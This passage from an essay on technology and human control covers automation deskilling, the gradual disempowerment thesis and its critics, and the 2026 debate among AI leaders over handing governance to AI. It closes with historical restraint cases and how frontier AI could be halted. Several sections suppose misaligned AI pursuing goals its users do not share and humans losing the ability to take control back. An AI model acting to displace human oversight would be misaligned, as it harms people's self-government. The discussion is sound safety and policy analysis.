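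Heidegger's account also gives people no help in choosing between technologies. A kidney dialysis machine and a nuclear missile both belong to Enframing, because both depend on treating the world as something to measure and order. In the 1949 lecture from which he developed his essay, Heidegger called mechanised agriculture in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. The difference between the two matters far more than anything they share, but his account makes the similarity central. The comparison would be bad whoever made it, and it is worse coming from Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933.

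Heidegger's defenders can fairly say that in the essay he was asking how modern people see the world, and that people must use other kinds of reasoning to decide which machines to build. But people still need to make those decisions, and the reasoning they need includes the calculation of costs and risks, which Heidegger thought was displacing every other way of thinking.

Jonas and Winner avoid this problem because they judge particular cases. Jonas could welcome heart surgery and reject a weapon that threatened humanity's survival. Winner compares an organisation's goals before and after it acquired its equipment, and the results differ between organisations. Their claims are less sweeping than Heidegger's, and people can use them.

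### The people who do the shaping

Another objection is that talk of systems and outlooks hides the people in charge. Hipólito and Podosky make the same complaint about talk of runaway machines. They accept that AI may give people good reason to fear for humanity's future, but trace the danger to how powerful organisations use their control.

Heidegger's own example supports them. He says that the forester works under the demands of profit-making in the timber industry, and that newspapers and magazines shape what the public thinks. People owned those companies and made those decisions, but Heidegger mentions them only as further links in the chain. A forester who disliked his situation might have done more to change it by joining a union than by contemplating the essence of technology.

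People also directed the AI models in the persuasion experiments: researchers chose which side each model would argue and wrote its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that outside the laboratory, companies that build the best models could gain influence by deciding which positions those models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. The companies, rather than the public, would then have voluntarist control over the public's opinions.

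The objection is strongest against Heidegger. It is weaker against Winner, because powerful people can also adapt their aims to their instruments. One way to separate the two explanations is to see what happens when the people in charge change. If new managers with the same equipment pursue different goals, the old managers' power was the better explanation. If they soon pursue the same goals, as Ellul would have expected, the equipment and the organisation around it matter more. Feenberg's proposal to give citizens a say in technical design would help in the first case. In the second, it would help only if citizens could also decide what equipment to build or keep, since they might otherwise adapt to it as the managers had.

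## How handing decisions to machines weakens the power to take them back

People can lose the ability to act on their aims, even when those aims have not changed, if they let a machine do a task for so long that nobody else can do it. Usually, people first defer to the machine because it does the task better or more cheaply. They then practise less, and employers stop hiring and training people for the work. Anyone who later wants people to do the task again has to rebuild both the skill and the organisation behind it, which is one way a technology becomes entrenched.

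The US Naval Academy went through these stages and then reversed them. In the late 1990s it stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It resumed the lessons in 2015, partly out of fear of cyberattacks. Restarting was fairly easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

### Bainbridge's ironies

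*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this problem for people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but the operators still have to do the tasks that designers could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators are also supposed to notice when the machine makes a bad decision, although the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

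Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who has only monitored a plant for several years is a beginner again at running it, and has to step in just when the plant is behaving strangely, often with little time to think. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

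### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that this raised the share of examinations that detect at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use AI during colonoscopies perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the AI. The 19 doctors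 had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

This was an observational study, and the same doctors might have found fewer adenomas in the later months even without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

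The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could produce this pattern, since a centre that had three unusually good months will usually do less well in the next three. But this would not explain why the average across all four centres fell.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

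| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed detectably better or worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they did not learn to find more without it.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from about 23 percent, which would be a fall, to about 31 percent, which would be a rise. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

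Both results could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, so they may have looked less carefully when it was off without having lost any ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for decades, and lapsed attention is much easier to restore than a lost skill. Neither study tested Bainbridge's most serious worry, that some people would never learn to work without the machine. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. According to The Decoder, experts responded to the Polish study by calling for performance monitoring and regular practice without AI, much as Bainbridge had recommended for operators.

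### When deferring is reasonable

Refusing to defer to a better judge also has drawbacks. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* and summarised it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

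Suppose the AI and a physician make their mistakes independently. On the very hard cases, only the AI would be right 53 percent of the time (0.83 × 0.64), and only the physician would be right 6 percent of the time (0.17 × 0.36). So when exactly one is right, it is the AI about nine times in ten. If both tend to fail on the same cases, the AI's advantage in disagreements is even larger. A physician who knows only that the two disagree should therefore follow the AI.

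Simulated cases leave out what a doctor would learn from seeing the patient, and such an observation may justify overruling the AI. But recognising when it does takes skill, and doctors who always defer will get little practice at it. A hospital can therefore end up with nobody able to check the AI, even if deferring was the right decision for every patient.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, does not treat deference as a problem in itself, since someone who follows good advice towards their own ends loses nothing by it. That changes when they can no longer tell whether the advice is good. In a 2025 interview reported in tv3.lt's *„Mes darysime tai, ką jis panorės“*, Altman described how this could happen by accident. In his scenario, people get used to following advice that is nearly always right. The AI then improves until they cannot understand its advice,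 but the advice still works, so everyone who wants to remain competitive ends up following it.

### Gradual disempowerment

A whole society could go through the same stages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI seized power. They think economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and so cannot neglect people for long. If AI replaced this work, the systems would no longer depend on people, and people's deliberate influence would then weaken too.

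Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend their wages on food, housing and whatever else they want. If AI did the work more cheaply, households would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what households want.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on. A way of life that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, as has almost happened to the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex. AI models can write and exchange material without a human author or reader, so ideas that harm people could spread without this limit.

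States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government that raised its revenue from AI companies and used AI in its offices and army would have less to fear from its citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue offer an imperfect precedent: they need less from taxpayers and often give them less say.

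Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Voters might ask the state to tax AI companies and share the proceeds, but a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to agree. Citizens with little income cannot easily fund campaigns or newspapers to persuade it. If AI also produced most of what people read, they might come to see human judgement in government as inefficient and stop objecting when officials removed it.

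### Whether everyone would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts the point about culture but doubts that all humans would lose power. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned the machines. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of an economy's income and returns on property 40 percent. If wages disappeared, property owners would receive all the income and everyone else nothing.

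Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality among humans, unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its users do not share. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that owning something does not guarantee control over it. Owners depend on the state to enforce their rights, and people who cannot earn a wage have nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing them. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say over taxation or government spending. Others objected that English kings did not lose this power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. The history partly supports both sides, since rulers noticed that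 they were losing power and resisted, but failed largely because they needed money and soldiers that other people controlled.

Davidson also asks how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could lose power if truthful AI advisers warned them in time. These leaders would be few in number, would deal with one another repeatedly, and would all have a strong reason to cooperate. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Wiblin that ordinary competition would produce a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned AI. Good advice alone would not end a prisoner's dilemma, though AI that could check whether rivals were keeping their promises might help.

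Davidson also objects that people could respond to a gradual process as it unfolded, understanding it better than they do today. They probably would understand it better, but they might also have less power to respond, since a strike, for instance, works only while the employer needs the strikers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People often resist when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom, and their resistance can change how a technology develops. A survey cited by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* already shows signs of resistance, with 57 percent of Americans opposing the construction of a data centre in their community.

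The objections make it less likely that every human would lose power, but most people could still lose their influence while a small group kept its own. Opposition would become less effective as workers, soldiers and taxpayers had less to withhold.

### The dispute of November and December 2026

Leaders of AI companies have recently argued in public about whether people should ever hand governing decisions to AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, the argument began when sources told Axios that many people at Anthropic wanted superintelligent AI to take over some of humanity's decisions, and that executives at other companies objected. Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he thought so. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were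 right, he wrote, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

Altman said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." According to Castro, Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase about handing over governance. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also rejected a handover. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that the idea was nevertheless very common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them think it is good. On 1 December, Marshall (2026) warned in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that machines might soon take over key decisions across global society.

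Davidson's notes include a short argument that withholding control from a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and the AI might do better in every respect. Amodei could accept all of this and still refuse to hand over control, because he thinks people have a right to govern themselves even if they do it badly. Someone who cares only about results also has a reason to hesitate, since people who handed over control because they wrongly believed an AI was aligned might be unable to take it back once they discovered their mistake.

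Amodei distinguishes governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supports much of the automation of these tasks, but wants limits where automation would eliminate many jobs or let AI build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He thinks the other companies sell much the same products, and he calls their slogans about human control "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

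The distinction is clear enough for a single task, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of power that could come about through many. Suppose a ministry uses AI to assess benefit claims, draft regulations and summarise the public's objections. The minister still makes every decision, but if the officials who once did this work have left, the minister may be able to do little except sign. Amodei and Altman agree that nobody should decide to hand over government, but this does not rule out the accident Altman described in 2025.

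### Whether control over AI is always good

The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions an assumption that Amodei and Altman share. In a 2022 work that Chin and colleagues summarise, he points out that self-control is usually good, but control over others is not, as slavery shows. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be wrong. Vacek (2023) replied that people should still have limited but considerable control over AI.

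Nyholm's comparison is strongest if an AI can be wronged, which is disputed. Even if it can, people would not have to let AI govern them, because refusing to be ruled by someone is different from enslaving them. Chin and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by asking whether people can reach their own goals, which does not always require controlling AI. For example, a town that can still feed its inhabitants when an AI stops working has kept control of something important without controlling the AI.

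### Building tools instead of agents

One proposed remedy is to build AI that helps people with a task instead of agents that do the whole task. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) recommends favouring tools that increase their users' autonomy. A doctor who uses such a tool still has to do the rest of the work, and so keeps most of the necessary skills.

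The Polish study shows why this may not be enough. An AI that marks spots on a screen is a tool, and the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, but detection may have suffered when doctors worked without the AI. How people use a tool therefore matters too. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing", which makes users think before they accept a machine's advice. For example, a doctor could record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

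Competition is a bigger obstacle. *Who's in Charge?* warns that important work could drift away from human values if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone even when the teams' results serve those values less well. If agents prove cheaper than these teams, companies that use only tools will lose business unless their rivals have to do the same. O'Neill and colleagues recognise that incentives matter, and want to treat AI as a commons and stop making economic growth the overriding goal. This might reduce the pressure to automate, but it is much harder than changing a product's design.

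### Withdrawing a technology to learn what depends on it

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner suggested that technologies that foster more dependency should count as inferior, because people whose lives depend on a system they do not understand are not free to change it. People may not know how dependent they are while the system is working, so he recommended that groups agree in advance to give up a technology for a time and study what happens.

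Winner proposed studying technologies by doing without them. He called this "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, though he did not want anyone to smash anything or endanger lives. A group might give up cars, television or telephones and record the discomforts, habits and needs that appeared, much as a doctor observes an addict in withdrawal. An institution could disconnect one important link in its technical system. Winner expected some confusion, but thought it would show people what the technology had been doing for them, so they could decide whether to take it back, and in what form. He also suggested not repairing some systems when they broke down.

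In the last phase of the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, although for a medical purpose, by taking the AI away and measuring what the doctors could still do. The inexperienced doctors had found polyps in about 8 more of every 100 patients while using AI, so some patients may go without treatment they need while doctors practise unaided. A hospital could reduce this risk by having a second doctor or the AI check the recordings afterwards.

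Winner's method works less well for a whole economy. A company that gave up AI for a month would learn what its own staff could still do, but not what would happen if its suppliers and customers gave it up too. It might also lose business to rivals, so companies would probably have to do it together or under a common rule. A short trial may exaggerate the long-run harm, because people relearn skills and find substitutes over time, or understate it, because stocks and experienced staff have not yet run out.

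Withdrawing an automated system for a trial period can reveal that people have lost a skill, but the trial alone cannot restore it. Timing matters because people who learned the work before automation can teach it only until they retire or forget it.

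## Technologies that were deliberately stopped, delayed or redirected

Governments and scientists have sometimes given up a technology with no plan to return to it, unlike the group in Winner's proposal, which would give up cars for a month knowing it could have them back. Such restraint is the hardest test for the thesis of autonomous technology, because if no human will effectively guides technical change, nobody should be able to stop a feasible technology that powerful people want. Sociologists began with the easier task of showing that people can alter a technology's design.

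### How the bicycle got its shape

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) argued that engineers usually have several workable designs and that social groups decide which one survives. Sociologists call this approach the social construction of technology. Its main example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, whose rider sat almost directly above a huge front wheel, so a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars.

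Builders made the front wheels of high-wheeled bicycles even larger for athletic young men, who liked the danger. For people who considered these bicycles unsafe, builders lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back, as in Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility", meaning that groups disagree about what an object is for and so push its design in different directions.

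The disagreement ends in what they call closure. Sometimes an advertiser declares the problem solved. The makers of the Facile bicycle promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. In other cases people adopt a design because it solves a different problem. John Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not mind, and the public laughed at how it looked. But the tyre was also faster, and after riders using it began winning races, every serious racer soon adopted it.

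Pinch and Bijker are right that nothing forces people to judge bicycles by their speed on a track. But once cyclists had chosen that test, the air tyre won because of the physical properties of rubber and air, which cyclists could not control. The recumbent bicycle, on which the rider leans back with feet forward, shows how much the choice of test matters. In 1933 a rider on a recumbent broke the record for distance covered in an hour, and the following year the sport's governing body excluded the design from racing. Ahmed and colleagues (2014) use the case to show how one dominant actor can shut out a rival design.

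Pinch and Bijker paid less attention to that kind of power. *The Social Construction of Technology* finds little research on how organisations and the economy limit what groups can choose. Winner's complaint that a technology's origins need not explain its consequences also applies, since people who had no say in a design still have to live with it. Ellul could accept the whole history of the bicycle, because none of the groups involved was deciding whether there should be bicycles.

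### Users and movements that changed a design

Feenberg's *Democratic Rationalization* disputes two determinist claims. It uses the bicycle to dispute the claim that technology develops along a single track, and an 1844 debate in the British Parliament to dispute the claim that society must adapt to its machines. Factory owners had machines suited to child workers, and their spokesman, Sir James Graham, warned that shorter hours for women and children would be fatal in competition with foreign producers. Parliament restricted child labour anyway, and industry adapted. Children went to school, and engineers came to design machines for the more skilled adults they became.

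Regulation of American steamboats took longer. Their boilers often exploded, and Philadelphia consulted experts about the problem in 1816, but Congress passed no effective law until 1852. About 5,000 people died in the meantime. Owners argued that rising passenger numbers proved the public accepted the risk. After the law required thicker boiler walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell sharply. Feenberg observes that people soon stop regarding such a requirement as a cost, because they no longer consider a boiler without a safety valve a proper boiler.

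Andrew Feenberg calls it "democratic rationalization" when the people who live with a technology force changes that make it serve more of their needs. In the 1980s the French telephone company gave subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, to search databases. Many used it mainly to chat anonymously with strangers, often about sex, and so turned an information service into a means of communication. In the United States, AIDS patients challenged rules that limited access to experimental drugs. The rules were meant to protect patients, but for people with an incurable disease a drug trial was often the only treatment available. Many patients already belonged to gay rights networks, which helped them organise and win wider access.

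These cases refute the idea that a technology dictates one social arrangement, and Graham's failed prediction is a reason to be wary of similar predictions today. They also show how limited such victories can be. Minitel users changed what the network was for, but the telephone company still owned it. Feenberg later wrote in *Critical Constructivism* that the Internet had come under the control of a few large corporations. In each case, people redirected a technology while it kept growing.

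### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a technology that many governments wanted and most gave up. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were at most seven. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today.

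Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he added the condition "unless we are successful". Within five months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had banned all tests except those underground, so the condition was partly met. People often cite his words as a failed forecast, but nobody can say how many nuclear powers there would have been without the ban.

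Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* finds that 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired usable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Some countries stopped because the work was too hard or expensive. Others, including South Korea and Taiwan, stopped under heavy American pressure, and many US allies relied on American weapons instead of having their own.

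The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fully explain the limited spread of nuclear weapons. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the treaty was weak at first. It had no effective verification, and France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. Inspections improved after 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite belonging to the treaty.

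A more ambitious plan had already failed. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers conclude from this that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead, and that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible.

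Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for almost six decades, but they have been much less successful at limiting the number of weapons. The nine nuclear states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired the next month, and SIPRI expects the long decline in the world total to reverse.

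Inspections have also broken down in Iran, the most worrying case. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, international inspectors have visited only one power plant. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that they cannot confirm what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent needed for a bomb. The Insider reports that in November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

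### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Restraint has worked best with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The industry disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. They later agreed to end production almost completely.

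Companies gave up CFCs much more readily once they could sell replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Countries therefore gained little by staying out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Scientists can check compliance with the ban on CFCs by sampling the air, without access to factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

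The phase-out of CFCs shows that an entrenched and profitable technology can be stopped. But refrigerators remained in use, and some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce as well. The incandescent light bulb is a similar case. *Pulling the plug on a technology*, part of Zahar Koretsky's research on abandoned technologies at Maastricht University, describes the bulb's end as a rare agreement between industry, governments and consumers on a more sustainable alternative.

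### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His government had nuclear weapons, saw little military use for germs, and did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 governments agreed on a treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections.

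The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat, which appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work, employed thousands of scientists and technicians on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

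The United States gave up biological weapons for its own reasons, three years before it signed the treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed the same treaty but kept its program, because it thought it could gain an advantage and nobody was in a position to catch it. Inspection would have been difficult even with Soviet consent, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators.

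### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

Scientists have tried to hold back two biological technologies mainly by agreeing among themselves. One is heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that using it for pregnancies would be irresponsible until its safety was established and society broadly agreed.

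In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already prevent fathers from passing it to their children, so the girls had little to gain. Several foreign scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans but not made them public. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

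The agreement failed to prevent the births of gene-edited children, but He Jiankui's punishment gave other researchers a reason not to follow him, and by 2025 no one else had publicly announced such a birth. Most couples who carry a genetic disease have an alternative to editing, since clinics can test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. This restraint is recent, however, and in 2025 investors were funding American companies that hoped to make embryo editing safe enough to use.

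The other technology, mirror bacteria, does not yet exist. Many of life's molecules have a mirror image, as a left hand does, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural predators could digest it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants without much resistance. They thought building one was at least a decade away and asked researchers not to try unless someone could show that it would be safe.

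Some of the scientists who called for a halt to mirror-cell research had been working towards such cells, so they were giving up something they wanted. They did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce. Some researchers who study these molecules still fear that rules against a distant danger will obstruct useful work.

This is an attempt to escape Collingridge's dilemma by acting while change is still easy. As Jonas recommended, it treats one plausible route to disaster as reason enough to act. Its success so far is weak evidence that restraint will last, because nobody has yet had the ability to build the organism and chosen not to. That restraint will be tested when the remaining steps are cheap and a laboratory could become famous by taking them.

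### Did Japan give up the gun?

Writers on technological restraint often mention Tokugawa Japan. Maas (2022), in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, lists a 250-year ban on firearms, while *Resistance is futile, or is it?* (2025) says only that the shogunate severely restricted production. Noel Perrin popularized the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which described a warrior class that returned to the sword.

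But Japan's gunsmiths never stopped work, and historians have since found that lords kept guns in their armouries and that farmers used large numbers of them to protect crops from boar and deer. Japan is therefore a poor example of a society renouncing a weapon, though a reasonable one of a government limiting its spread and improvement. The shoguns' controls also coincided with a long peace after 1615, when few people needed better weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the stagnation was due to the controls.

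### What these cases can prove

People chose all these cases because they already knew about them. Maas argues that such lists are too short because the weapons governments rejected are much less well known than the ones they built. Few people have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

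Lists of deliberately stopped technologies also include some that people dropped because they did not work well enough. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous. He attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s partly to its unmanly image, but its batteries were also heavy and gave it a short range. He acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, and finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases.

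AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a stricter test, looking for cases where someone had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. By 2023 the project had investigated only three: nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It lists CFCs and human genetic engineering as plausible cases it has not investigated.

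The project estimates that avoiding vaccine trials of this kind led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic. This estimate is very rough, but it illustrates how stopping a technology can also do harm.

Nobody has counted the attempts to restrain technologies, so a list of successes cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Bleek's figures for nuclear weapons come closest to such a count, because they include the countries that went ahead. Of the 31 countries in those figures, 21 stopped short, but this is not a 68 percent success rate for restraint, because some of the 21 could not have built a bomb.

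Most of these cases are also too recent to call the restraint permanent. A delay may still be useful. In 1974 biologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed most of them within about two years under safety rules they had written in the meantime.

The case of CFCs alone is enough to refute a universal claim. But Ellul's claim was about techniques as a whole, and the evidence fits that claim better, because people usually gave up one technique when they had another. Refrigerator makers switched to a new coolant, allies relied on another country's nuclear weapons, and couples turned to embryo testing.

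### Conditions that recur, and how well AI meets them

Three features explain much of the difference between the cases: how much someone could gain by violating the restriction, whether a substitute was available, and whether outsiders could detect a violation.

| Technology | Gain from breaking ranks | Substitute | Can outsiders detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Large for a threatened state | An ally's protection | Usually, if inspectors have access |
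| CFCs | Small once replacements existed | Other chemicals | Yes, by sampling the air |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely |
| Heritable genome editing | Fame, and perhaps profit | Embryo testing | Rarely before a birth |
| Mirror bacteria | Fame, once feasible | Mirror molecules | Unclear, but few laboratories have the skills |
| Frontier AI | Very large, in money and power | Existing or specialised AI | Large training runs yes, copied models no |

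Powerful states also mattered, because the United States could threaten and protect its allies, and rich countries could pay poorer ones to replace CFCs. No single condition was enough. The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though they had substitutes, because it expected to gain from them and did not expect to be caught.

AI is easiest to restrain while developers are training the largest models. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines what governments would need to do this. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and is not the Barnett who co-wrote Mechanize's essay on inevitability. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *Technical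 Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts the number of advanced chip factories in the dozens, and these depend on a handful of suppliers for essential equipment and memory.

Chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few large plants. Few researchers can advance the most capable models, and a secret programme that recruited many of them might attract attention. The United States and China lead the field and could each bring allies into an agreement. Barnett notes that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

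Under Barnett's scheme, existing AI could serve as the substitute. People could keep using today's models unless they were dangerous, so a hospital or a software company would lose only future improvements. That is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI, although it would matter greatly to investors who have already paid for those improvements.

The comparison with uranium no longer holds once a model exists. A frontier model can run on a few chips, and the weights of the leading open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with its production records, but nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. A government that waited until a model had proved dangerous would have to control its use on small machines, a task closer to policing biological weapons than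 nuclear ones.

US controls on encryption are a discouraging precedent for controlling software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, notes that the United States used arms-export rules to limit the private use of encryption until 1996. In 1991 an American programmer released a strong encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the Internet. Supporters later printed its code as a book, because the rules did not cover books.

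Training will also become easier to hide. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips, ten would be enough after about eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two years at the faster one. Enriching uranium has also become easier, but over decades. A limit on computing power would therefore need to fall every year or be combined with restrictions on research, and compliance with those restrictions is harder to check. Monitoring human researchers would also achieve little if AI could do the research.

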